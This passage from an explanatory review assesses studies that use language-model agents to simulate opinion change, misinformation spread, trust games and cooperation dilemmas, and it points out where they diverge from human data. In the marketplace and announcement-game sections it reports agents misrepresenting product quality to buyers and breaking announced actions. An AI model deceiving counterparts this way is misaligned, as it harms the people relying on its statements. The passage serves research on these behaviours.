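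The simulations depended on the person's real first rating. Pohl and colleagues repeated the test but had each model guess that rating from the persona and the person's familiarity with the topic. All six models guessed too few extreme opinions and then predicted second ratings that differed significantly from the human ones. Having the real first rating makes the task easier, because repeating it is correct for everyone who did not change their mind. Removing the demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference in the three models tested without them. These details also did little to predict who changed their mind in the human data.

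Larger models in the same family usually made smaller errors, but some still leaned to one side. The Reddit comments are public, so they and people's reactions to them may have been in the models' training data. This would tend to make the models look more human than they are, which strengthens the evidence that they differ from people and weakens the evidence that they resemble them. The experiment covers a single opinion update on topics that the researchers chose because people could plausibly change their minds about them, so it can't show how well models would simulate opinions closely tied to identity, such as those on abortion.

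### Simulation drift

In a simulation with many rounds, each round starts from the opinions agents held at the end of the previous one, which may lead to what Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift". Even if the first round starts from real people's opinions, the second starts from opinions that include the model's errors. The models did reasonably well only when they started from real people's opinions, and agents get further from that condition as their opinions move away from the human starting point. Many simulations never meet the condition because they begin with randomly assigned opinions.

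Suppose that in each round a model has a 10% chance of wrongly moving a person with an extreme opinion towards neutral, and that it never moves anyone back. This error would be easy to overlook in one round, but after ten rounds it would have moved about 65% of the people who began with extreme opinions.

Pohl and colleagues tested only one round, so the build-up is a prediction. Fadel and colleagues' solo agents lost nearly half of their variance in a single round but barely changed over the remaining eight, so errors may level off instead of growing indefinitely. Like Pohl and colleagues' agents, they also moved towards neutral. Agents in groups, however, continued to lose variance and moved towards the extremes. Drift in a discussion may therefore go in the opposite direction from drift in a single agent, and researchers can't correct for it by measuring one agent's lean and subtracting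 it.

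## Misinformation

In a simulated discussion, recording what each agent thinks can be enough. Simulating the spread of a false claim also requires recording whether each agent has heard it and whether the agent passes it on, since an agent may doubt the claim and still share it.

### Believing, sharing and spreading

Belief is a judgement that the claim is true, and willingness to share is a decision about whether to pass it on. Spread is measured across the whole network, by how many agents the claim reaches and how fast. In people, any one of these can be high while another is low. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, cite earlier research in which people shared 16% of headlines they had judged inaccurate. People pass stories on to amuse friends or to show which side they are on. They may also believe a story and tell nobody, and a story that few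 people share can still travel far if one of them has a huge following.

Simulations often merge believing a claim with sharing it. Some count every agent that believes the claim as "infected", whether or not it would ever repeat it. Others record which agents forwarded the claim and assume that it had some influence on them.

### How a claim travels

To simulate how a claim spreads, a researcher places the agents on a graph and gives the claim to one of them, the seed. Whenever the claim reaches an agent, the program prompts the agent to decide whether to share it, sometimes including a friend's comment in the prompt. If the agent decides to share the claim, its neighbours receive it in the next round.

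Reach is the share of agents who have received the claim, and speed is usually the time until half of them have. A study can also report the share of agents who forward the claim, the share who believe it, or how much of its original wording or content survives.

Suppose each agent who shares a false story reaches four others who have not heard it, and half of them believe it. Believers share it 80% of the time and non-believers 20%, so the overall chance of sharing is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%.

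| Day | Newly reached | Believe | Share | Reached so far, with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 29 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 61 |

In a population of 100, the story reaches 29% of agents by day 3 and more than half by day 4. By day 3, 14 agents besides the seed believe the story and 14 have shared it. Of the 14 sharers, about 11 believe it and 3 don't. Each sharer reaches 4 agents, each with a 50% chance of sharing, so the number of new sharers doubles daily. If the chance of sharing fell below 25%, each sharer would produce fewer than one new sharer on average and the story would die out. In a real network, sharers increasingly reach people who have already heard the story, so growth slows and reach follows an S-shaped curve over time.

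### The first simulations

One of the first fake-news simulations with language-model agents, from 2024, tracked whether agents believed a story, but the agents did not decide whether to share it. It used thirty GPT-3.5 agents with random ages, education levels and Big Five traits. Each day, every agent heard the opinions of several others, newly chosen at random. The program condensed these opinions into a short-term memory and merged that into a long-term one. It then had the agent write a tweet and state whether it believed the story (1) or not (0).

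After 15 simulated days, all 30 agents believed a false political story, while 13 believed a false science story. The science result is closer to what Chuang and colleagues saw, where agents drifted towards accepted truth as they talked. With personas high in agreeableness and neuroticism, 26 agents ended up as believers, compared with 14 when personas were low in both. When an official spokesperson denied the political story several times, it took three times as long for half the agents to believe it, but 27 of the 30 still believed it at the end, compared with 28 after a single denial and 30 after none. The study recommended early and frequent denials, but these results support them only as a way to delay belief.

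Its case for realism is weak in two places. The study fitted its curves with an equation that epidemiologists use for diseases people can catch repeatedly, and it took the good fit as a sign of accuracy, but this doesn't show that the agents behave like people. *The PIMMUR Principles (2025)*, an audit of 576 simulation studies against six design criteria, also objects that the prompts explicitly told agents to show confirmation bias. An agent that holds on to a belief after such a prompt is following its instructions. This kind of steering is common. Among the audit's 31 studies of information diffusion and misinformation, only about 35% of those it could judge avoided it. These studies did better on using real-world data as a benchmark, at 69% compared with 36% overall.

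*The Stepwise Deception*, by Liu, Song and colleagues, simulates how a true story gradually becomes false as agents pass it along. Earlier work by some of the same researchers assumed that fake news exists from the start.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*, recorded how news was shared and how many agents it reached, but not whether they believed it. In each run, the researchers gave one of five fake political news items to the best-connected of about 300 GPT-3.5 agents. Each agent that heard the item decided whether to send it to its friends, and the simulation ran for seven days. They discarded runs in which the first agent declined to share, so the results cover only stories that had begun to spread.

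One study compared random, scale-free and high-brokerage networks, each with about twelve links per agent. In a high-brokerage network, a few agents connect otherwise separate, tight clusters. News reached half the agents fastest in the scale-free network and slowest in the high-brokerage one, where it spread quickly within a cluster but slowly between clusters. This follows from the structure of the networks, and a rule-based model would probably show the same.

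Agents high in extraversion or openness shared more. Li and colleagues present this as agreement with research on people, but the agreement partly reflects their prompt, which described high extraversion as being sociable and low extraversion as social withdrawal.

The study then tested three countermeasures. Encouraging agents to comment on what they shared had no significant effect, and some agents shared the story without believing it, to ask friends whether it was true. The other two measures began once 10% of agents had heard the story. One announced that it was false, and the other blocked the best-connected 20% of agents who also scored high on openness or extraversion.

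Blocking reduced forwarding in all three networks. The fact-check announcement reduced it in the random and high-brokerage networks but not significantly in the scale-free one, which is the type most like a social media platform. In the scale-free network, the announcement reduced the number of agents reached, but less than blocking did. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes both measures as effective "particularly in scale-free networks", where the announcement had worked worst, and *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a broad survey, repeats the claim.

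### A formula for who shares

If agents share news according to their personas, a formula might predict the whole cascade. Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, tested this with 128 GPT-3.5 agents, each linked to five random others. The agents were divided equally among 32 personality types, one for each combination of high and low scores on the Big Five traits. The news items were real reports of protests and attacks in the Philippines, so the study concerns the spread of news in general and doesn't examine falsehood or belief.

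At every step, the program asked each agent that had not yet shared the report whether it wanted to share it, once for each neighbour that had already done so. An agent that said yes counted as engaged for the rest of the run. The program did five runs of 15 steps for each of ten reports.

Tian and colleagues first fitted a logistic rule, which adds up the influences on a decision and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

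Pr(share) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In the version that gives each trait a single weight, x starts at −3.07 and rises by 7.63 if openness is high, 2.50 if extraversion is high and 1.63 if agreeableness is high. High neuroticism lowers it by 0.97, and conscientiousness has no detectable effect. An agent low on all five traits therefore shares a report of a peaceful protest about 4% of the time. High extraversion alone raises this to 36%, and high openness alone raises it to 99%. Violent events lower x by 1.22, but the effect is not statistically significant in this version.

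One word in the persona nearly determines whether an agent will share information about an event. When the researchers asked each personality type about 50 events, ten times each, the types fell into two groups, with average sharing rates of 5% and 82%.

The second model drops individual agents and follows only proportions. Such a model is called a mean-field approximation, because it treats every agent as meeting the average of the population. U₁ and U₂ are the proportions of agents in the reluctant and the eager group who have not shared yet, E is the proportion who have, and k = 5 is the number of neighbours:

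dU₁/dt = −k τ₁ U₁ E

dU₂/dt = −k τ₂ U₂ E

Agents who leave U₁ and U₂ enter E. The fitted rates were τ₁ = 0.0127 and τ₂ = 0.2852. When half the network has shared, an eager agent who has not yet shared does so at a rate of 5 × 0.2852 × 0.5 = 0.71 per step, or about an even chance within one step. For a reluctant agent the rate is 0.03, or roughly a 3% chance.

With these two numbers, the equations reproduced the average curve with a typical error of 2.2 percentage points, against 4.1 for the full logistic rule with its 33 fitted numbers. The comparison favours the equations, because the researchers fitted them to the curve and fitted the logistic rule to individual decisions. The equations also imply that everybody shares in the end, because the set-up keeps asking agents and never lets them lose interest, but the simulated curve flattened between 80% and 90%.

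The fit is good evidence that GPT-3.5 agents with short personality prompts behave in regular patterns. Tian and colleagues did not compare the curves with human sharing, so the study doesn't show whether people would split as cleanly into eager and reluctant sharers.

### Rewriting the story

A story can also change as agents pass it on. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten short news articles along chains of 30 GPT-4o agents, each of which rewrote the version it received. The study used 21 personas, such as a young parent, a conservative religious leader and a medical expert. After every rewrite, another language model checked whether ten factual questions about the original could still be answered correctly from the new version.

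The misinformation index is the number of questions that failed, from 0 to 10. The study averaged it over the chain and called the result a "factual error" up to 1, a "lie" up to 3 and "propaganda" above that. When all 30 agents in a chain had the same persona, 66 of the 210 combinations of persona and article (31%) reached the propaganda level. The young parent had the highest average, 5.5, while neutral news agencies, investigative journalists and technical and medical experts stayed below 2. In chains of mixed personas, 179 of 210 (85%) reached the propaganda level.

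The labels overstate what the index measures. An article cut to half its facts, all of them still correct, scores 5 and counts as propaganda. The personas also had editorial instructions. The left-wing one, for instance, had to prioritise social justice and highlight corporate exploitation. A mixed chain almost certainly includes several of the agents that rewrite most heavily, and later agents usually can't recover what one of them drops. This alone may explain the jump from 31% to 85%. In some mixed chains the index rose to 5 and then fell back to 0 or 1, which is odd because each agent saw only the previous version. Either later agents guessed the missing details or the checker was inconsistent.

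The agents in these chains did not believe or disbelieve anything, and they could not decline to pass the article on. People form beliefs about what they read and can choose not to share it, so a dull or implausible version may go no further. There is also reason for caution about message decay in general. *The PIMMUR Principles* rebuilt five published experiments under stricter conditions, and the decay of messages in a "telephone game" was among the effects that vanished or reversed.

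### Fact-checking on a simulated platform

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) gave agents more of the choices that users have, letting them like, share, comment on or ignore posts, and in some conditions flag them or write notes. Each simulation began with 50 agents on a scale-free network and ran for 40 steps, with one false post for every nine true ones.

The researchers first compared agents with people. They surveyed 204 participants about their backgrounds and values, built an agent from each person's answers, and showed both groups the same 30 posts. The average numbers of likes and comments per post did not differ significantly, though people shared slightly more posts. As in Pohl and colleagues' test of opinion updates, the averages can match even if individual agents don't behave like the people they are based on.

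False posts in the simulation did not spread faster or further than true ones, although a well-known study of Twitter found that false news did. Without any fact-checking, false posts made up a tenth of the total but drew only 2% to 3% of the interactions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training makes them avoid doubtful content. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If they are right, the agents are poorly suited to studying how falsehoods attract attention, because they are unusually unlikely to engage with false posts.

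The paper also reports that fact-checking suppressed misinformation and raised engagement with true posts. It tested notes written by the agents themselves, an outside checker (another language model that could take posts down) and a combination. Adding up the likes, shares and comments in its results gives a less tidy picture. Each cell shows interactions with false posts, then with true posts:

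| Model | No fact-checking | Agents' notes | Outside checker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 / 6,460 | 125 / 9,322 | 736 / 14,489 | 395 / 13,389 |
| GPT-4o | 12 / 346 | 35 / 1,145 | 374 / 6,939 | 249 / 7,123 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 / 1,120 | 0 / 1,495 | 349 / 13,508 | 12 / 16,288 |

Interactions with false posts fell in only three of the nine comparisons with the unmoderated platform, and their share of all interactions fell in five. Fact-checking mostly made the agents more active, towards both true and false posts. In the Claude simulation, the outside checker did not correctly identify any false posts, yet engagement with true posts rose twelvefold. Something other than the removal of false posts must have caused that increase, perhaps the altered prompts.

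Interactions are also a poor measure of spread. Most interactions with false posts were comments, which may well be rebuttals. Agents shared false posts fewer than ten times in eleven of these twelve conditions, and never in the four with DeepSeek-V3.

Simulating how news spreads can already help detect fake news, even if the simulation doesn't resemble a whole society. In *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had agents react to a fresh news item and gave those reactions to a fake-news detector as extra evidence, which improved the detector's accuracy.

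### 1,571 people and their simulated counterparts

All of these cascades depend on individual agents' decisions, and Choi and colleagues checked such decisions against people's. They used three existing online surveys that had asked people whether they believed certain false claims and whether they would share them.

One 2023 survey asked 486 Americans about health claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals or that a copper bracelet treats diabetes. Another, from 2025, showed 377 Americans climate memes, one of which claimed that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity. The third asked 708 South Koreans in 2020 about political rumours from the pandemic, such as that the government was restricting tests to lower case numbers before an election.

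The surveys had also recorded each person's demographics, attitudes and habits (such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use), and personal network. Respondents named and described the people they talked to, so the data included how many discussion partners they had, how many of these knew one another, and their partners' political leanings.

Choi and colleagues wrote all this into a profile and had language models answer as that person. They asked about belief and sharing in separate queries with the same profile. They tested 13 set-ups, with models that included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.1 Fast and the open model Olmo 3.1, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They repeated everything with the profile in a different order and with summary scores in place of individual answers.

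On the surface, the simulated answers were passable. Their distribution was roughly right, though this varied by model and topic, and they correlated modestly with the answers of the matching people. For belief, the correlation between a person's answers and the average of the models' answers was between 0.24 and 0.32. For sharing, it was 0.28 on health, 0.15 on climate and no better than chance (0.02) on the Korean rumours.

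The larger errors were in how the answers related to one another. In the table, "predictable" means the share of the differences between respondents that a statistical model could predict from their profiles, when tested on respondents left out of its training data.

| | Health: people | Health: simulated | Climate: people | Climate: simulated | Politics: people | Politics: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
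| Correlation of belief and sharing | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Belief, predictable | 7% | 83% | 10% | 76% | 23% | 74% |
| Sharing, predictable | 19% | 86% | 21% | 75% | 4% | 58% |

Simulated people rarely share claims they don't believe. Their profiles also almost determine their responses, whereas real people's profiles explain between 4% and 23% of the differences between them. Reordering the profile or using summary scores had little effect.

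The researchers removed one block of profile information at a time and measured how much predictive power was lost. In the human data, attitudes and personal networks both contributed substantially. In the simulated data, attitudes dominated throughout, and removing the network information made almost no difference. Two people with the same politics and the same trust in science would get nearly the same simulated answer even if only one of them regularly spent time with conspiracy theorists.

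Part of the gap in predictability comes from the method. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all 13 set-ups before this analysis, which removes noise, while each person answered only once. The prompt also told the models to answer "based ONLY on the profile", which leaves out everything else that makes a person's answers hard to predict. Comparing single models with single people would probably show a smaller gap. But averaging would preserve any consistent effect of the network, so it can't explain why the network mattered so little.

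To look for a cause, Choi and colleagues examined 42,583 written chains of reasoning and passages from Olmo's training data. In both, trust in science and social media use came up often in connection with misinformation, and the models' reasoning mentioned personal networks much less. The models may be reproducing the explanations that researchers and journalists write about most. Choi and colleagues call this evidence exploratory and claim no causal link. Some of the mismatch could also come from the surveys' use of online panels, or from having to translate the Korean material and describe the climate memes in words.

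### What the distortions do to a simulated cascade

Choi and colleagues simulated answers but not spread, so the consequences for cascades are an inference. The worked cascade gives an idea of their size. In it, 80% of believers and 20% of non-believers shared the story, a correlation of 0.6, which is about the human figure for health. For simulated respondents with a correlation near the models' 0.93, the percentages would be more like 96% and 4%. Either way, half of those who hear the story share it, and it reaches about 4,100 people in ten days.

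Suppose a correction halves the share who believe the story, from 50% to 25%. Among people, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% still share it, each sharer produces 1.4 new sharers, and after ten days the story has reached about 280 people. Among the agents, only 27% share it, each sharer produces 1.08 new ones, and the story reaches about 59. The two cases differ only in how closely sharing follows belief, but the simulated audience is about a fifth of the real one. The example assumes that nobody hears the story twice and that a correction acts only through belief. Simulations could also underrate measures that act on sharing directly, such as a prompt to stop and think, because agents rarely share what they don't believe, which leaves little sharing for the prompt to prevent.

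The excess predictability of simulated agents matters most when a countermeasure targets types of people. The 2024 simulation with the official spokesperson suggested tailoring denials to agreeable personalities, who made up many of its stubborn believers. Targeting by personality would reach most of the susceptible agents in a simulated population. But if profiles explain as little as they did in these surveys, it would miss many susceptible people and include many who were never at risk. Li and colleagues' result on blocking is less vulnerable to this problem, since cutting off the best-connected accounts should slow a story whatever their owners' personalities.

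The neglect of personal networks is harder to carry over to simulations. In Choi and colleagues' test, the network was described in a profile, and the models made little use of it. In a running simulation, an agent receives actual messages from its neighbours, and language models can be so responsive to these that they give up correct answers when a wrong one is repeated. Agents may therefore react too little to who a person's contacts are and too much to those contacts' most recent messages. A simulated rumour could then spread easily through a group in which real people would have had friends to talk them out of it.

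## Trust

Trust, as economists and psychologists study it, means accepting a risk because one expects someone else to behave well, as when a person lends money to a friend who has promised to repay it. By contrast, an agent that believes a neighbour's false story usually loses nothing by it.

A person who lends money to a friend may trust the friend to repay it, but may also be generous and not care about repayment, or may enjoy risk. Someone who sees only the loan can't tell these motives apart, so experimenters use games that differ in a single rule to separate them. Trustworthiness is a trait of the friend, who shows it by repaying.

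### The trust game and the dictator game

In the trust game, the first player gets 10 dollars and decides how much of it to send to a second player, usually a stranger. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends. The second player then decides how much, if any, to return.

If the first player sends 6 dollars, the second receives 18. If the second then returns 9, the first ends with 13 and the second with 9, so both have gained. If the second returns nothing, they end with 4 and 18. The first player breaks even when the second returns a third of what they received. A second player who cares only about money keeps everything, and a first player who expects this sends nothing. Economists therefore use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

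The amount sent also includes some generosity, because many people would give a stranger something even if they expected nothing back. The dictator game measures that part. It has the same 10 dollars and tripling, but the second player can't return anything and the first player knows it. The difference between the amounts sent in the two games is the money that people send because they expect some of it back.

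### GPT-4 and people in the same games

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of trust in language-model agents. It used six games, 53 personas written by GPT-4, and models ranging from small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna up to GPT-4. Each persona had a name, age, gender, address, job and background. The human data came from earlier experiments by other researchers.

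The study concluded that the agents generally show trust. It did so because most of them sent a positive amount within the 10-dollar limit, and their written beliefs, desires and intentions explained the amount. The first reason is weak, because it also applies to an agent that sends money in the dictator game. The second relies on the agents' explanations, and *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it acts as it does.

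Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, found a related problem, that models' stated beliefs about trust did not always match their agents' behaviour. They asked three open models how traits such as age or openness would affect trust, then had 50 personas play the trust game. The typical correlation between the predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. When Llama 3.1 70B was not shown the rules of the game, its predicted ranking of the age groups was exactly the reverse of their ranking by how much money its agents then sent.

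The amounts themselves are better evidence. Xie and colleagues' second main conclusion is that GPT-4 shows "high behavioral alignment" with people, and two pairs of games can test this. Both games in the second pair offer a choice between a fixed sum and a risky option with a 46% chance of paying off. The outcome of the risky option depends on another person's conduct in one game and on a gamble in the other.

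| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in the trust game | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Sent in the dictator game | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Difference | $2.4 | $0.6 |
| Took the risk on a person | 54% | 72% |
| Took the risk on a gamble | 29% | 21% |
| Difference | 25 points | 51 points |

GPT-4 shifts in the same direction as people in both comparisons, which is what Xie and colleagues mean by alignment, but the sizes of the shifts differ greatly. The chance of getting something back adds 2.4 dollars to what people send and only 0.6 dollars to what GPT-4 sends. The 10-dollar limit doesn't explain the smaller increase, since a human-sized one would have taken GPT-4's agents only to 8.7 dollars. In the lottery games, by contrast, GPT-4's preference for relying on a person is about twice as large as the human one.

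When repayment becomes impossible in the trust game, people cut their transfers by 40%, but a simulation with GPT-4 agents would predict a cut of about 9%. The amount still sent looks like generosity, which makes up about 60% of what people send in the trust game and 91% of what GPT-4 sends. GPT-4's share is probably higher partly because the agents' dollars exist only in the prompt, so giving them away costs nothing. Training that rewards helpfulness may also play a part, though the study did not test either explanation.

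The statistical evidence is also weaker for GPT-4, with a p-value of 0.05 in a one-tailed test, against 0.01 for people. Llama 2 13B had a p-value of 0.03, yet the paper describes it as lacking the human tendency, presumably because its agents sent more when nothing could be returned.

Two further games varied the risk. In one, the first player could take a safe 10 dollars for each player or trust the second. If the second player behaved well, both got 15 dollars. If not, the first got 8 dollars and the second got 22. Someone who cares only about average winnings should trust once the chance that the second player behaves well exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. In the other game, a random draw with the same odds replaced the second player's choice. GPT-4's agents trusted more often as the odds improved, and their curve was closer to the human one than any other model's. However, people had named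 the lowest probability they would accept, while the researchers asked the agents about ten probabilities separately because the models had trouble naming a minimum.

### Repeated play, and trust in people or agents

In the sixth game, the same two players repeat the trust game, and the first player gets a fresh 10 dollars each round. Xie and colleagues found three common patterns in 16 human pairs from an earlier experiment. The second player usually returns more than the first sent, the share returned stays stable until the last round, and the amounts do not fluctuate widely. They then ran 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents and 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 agents. The three patterns appeared, in that order, in 14, 14 and 16 of the GPT-4 pairs and in 10, 9 and 7 of the GPT-3.5 pairs.

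These results are good evidence that GPT-4 agents play consistently, but weaker evidence that they play like people. The study describes human behaviour in this game as complex and varied, but gives no percentages for human pairs to compare with those for the agents. If many human pairs broke the patterns, then agents that nearly always follow them are more regular than people. Similar questions about cooperation arise when pairs of agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

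Xie and colleagues also told the agents whether the second player was a human or another language-model agent. Most models sent more money to humans. Vicuna 33B, for example, sent 40 cents more than usual to a human and 84 cents less than usual to an agent. In Soffer and colleagues' conformity experiments, by contrast, AI majorities swayed models more than human ones did. The models and tasks differ, but the two findings are compatible, because a model may treat another AI as a good source of answers and still give it less money.

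Trust was also easier to lower than to raise. Most models sent less money after the instruction "you must not trust the other player", and the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 sent 1.26 dollars less. Only a few models, including GPT-4, followed both this instruction and its opposite.

### What models expect a stranger to return

A decision to trust depends on how a player expects the other player to behave. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured this expectation in 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They call what a model expects before it has seen much evidence its trustworthiness prior.

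The model sees five earlier exchanges and predicts what fraction of the money the second player in the next exchange will return. The program uses this prediction to generate five new exchanges at random, shows them to the model in a fresh prompt, and repeats the cycle 30 times. Each set of examples contains only a little information, so the starting examples lose influence and the model's predictions come to reflect its own expectation.

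Suppose a model expects a return of 40% and gives this expectation as much weight as 10 dollars of evidence. Each set of five examples covers 75 dollars received. If the starting examples show a return of 80%, the model's estimate is (10 × 0.40 + 75 × 0.80) / 85, or about 75%. The next set of examples is based on that estimate, which gives a new estimate of about 71%. Ignoring random variation, the estimate falls to 41% after 30 steps. Yan and colleagues ran 270 such chains for each model, from nine starting points.

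The benchmark for the models was a meta-analysis of human trust games, in which second players returned 37.2% on average. Because the amount sent is tripled, a person who sends all 10 dollars gets back 11.16 at that rate, a small profit. A model that expects less than a third back has no financial reason to send anything. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns than people actually give, and the distributions for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, had two separate peaks. Newer models were therefore not reliably more human-like.

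This study compares what models expect with what people do. GPT-4.1's close match shows that it estimates accurately how much people return. It could have learned this from published research, which the prompt encourages it to use by giving it the role of a behavioural economics researcher. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the second player and tried to predict how much it would return. Predictions that used its elicited expectation had a typical error of 0.12, against 0.16 for predictions that assumed no particular expectation. The correlations with its actual choices were almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.79, so the expectation explains only a little of GPT-4.1's behaviour.

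### A market with dishonest sellers

Trust in a marketplace involves many strangers and a record of past conduct. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, over ten rounds. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, but learn the true quality only after paying.

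A high-quality product costs 4 dollars to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. A seller who passes off a low-quality product as high-quality earns 6 dollars, compared with 4 from an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer loses 4. Ratings were the only protection in half of the comparison, while in the other half sellers could also attach a warrant, a stake of 8 dollars that a cheated buyer could claim by paying a 1-dollar fee. A seller who cheats under a warrant loses 2 dollars if the buyer challenges, so cheating earns less on average than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

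With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales per run were deceptive, or 13%. With warrants, it was 14 of 462, or 3%, and the buyers' total gain almost doubled. Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit the weaknesses of rating systems, but their own analysis of the incentives supports a milder reading. Buyers bought every product on offer, so bad ratings did not reduce a seller's sales, and a seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time. Profit was the sellers' sole objective in the prompt, yet with ratings alone they were honest in 87% of sales. In interview questions, every seller chose to sell low quality in an imaginary final round, so their stated plans were more ruthless than their overall record.

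Financial pressure did not increase cheating either. When the researchers gave sellers a channel to talk to one another and posted alarming news in it, such as a large loan payment due in a week, deceptive sales in the ratings-only market averaged between 7 and 10 per run. The earlier market had no such channel, so the chance to talk may itself have made sellers more honest.

Because buyers never turned a product down, the simulation measures the sellers' trustworthiness far better than the buyers' trust. It has no human data of its own. Lei and colleagues report that, as in an experiment with human buyers, sellers misrepresent quality when only ratings restrain them, and warrants reduce this. But the sellers in that experiment also ran on language models. The agreement shows that such sellers behave similarly with human and simulated buyers, but it doesn't show whether human sellers would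 do the same.

### Scores that agents give one another

Researchers can also ask agents how much they trust each other. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six kinds of game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Afterwards it rated each of the others from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"), and the program put the ratings in that agent's next prompt.

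In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each earns 3 dollars if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a lone diner who orders the expensive dish earns 6.80 and leaves the others with 1.80. In groups that ran on a single model, the averages were:

| Model | Announcements broken | Earned per round | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | $2.00 | 1.17 |
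| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | $2.00 | 2.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | $2.99 | 1.07 |

The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They treated one another better than they had promised and earned almost the maximum for the group, but gave one another the lowest scores. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, everyone ordered the expensive dish throughout. These agents at first announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive one. Their scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 while earnings stayed at 2 dollars. The score therefore measures whether agents do what they announce, rather than whether others expect them to behave well.

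The agents' choices show something closer to trust. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent earned $0.02 per round against their $2.62, and the gap persisted over the ten rounds. Shi and colleagues do not compare the results with human behaviour, so the results concern only how language models treat one another.

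*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) found that stated trust did not match trusting behaviour in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The study tried to build trust through friendly conversation, scripted shared history or a prompt describing a long collaboration. It then tested the models with a psychological questionnaire about trust in a partner, investment games with budgets of up to 100,000 dollars, and arguments meant to change their minds. Across these methods, scores on the three tests had little correlation or a strongly negative one. Friendly conversation combined with a trusting prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Every method made the models easier to persuade with identically worded arguments.

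## Cooperation

The two players in the trust game have different roles and move in turn, whereas the players in a social dilemma usually all face the same choice. Researchers usually report the cooperation rate, the share of choices that favour the group.

### Three dilemmas and a coordination game

The smallest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs:

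| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| A player who cooperates earns | 2 | 0 |
| A player who defects earns | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

A public goods game puts a whole group in this position. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version taken from an experiment with people, in which four players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the others give everything,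 that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Economists call such a player a free rider.

In a shared-resource dilemma, players draw on a stock that regrows, such as fish in a lake. Whoever catches a fish keeps all of it, but everyone shares the loss of the fish it would have bred. Time matters more here than in the other two games, because even a selfish player has a reason to hold back if the others will too.

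Cooperation differs from coordination. In the naming game, matching the partner's letter rewards both players, so neither is tempted to do anything else. The stag hunt is closer to a dilemma. Two hunters might earn 5 each by hunting a stag together, while a hunter who goes after a hare earns 2 and one who hunts the stag alone earns nothing. Hunting the stag is each hunter's best choice if the other does the same, but a hunter who doubts the other may choose the hare. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt the stag, which selfishness can't explain.

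### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a shared-resource simulation that several later studies have extended. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The program then reveals the catches, lets the agents talk and doubles the remaining fish, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts up to 12 months.

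If the lake holds h tons and the agents take x, next month's stock is 2(h − x). The harvest is sustainable if 2(h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/2. From a full lake, the five agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each tries to take 12 tons instead, the first catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the third empties the lake.

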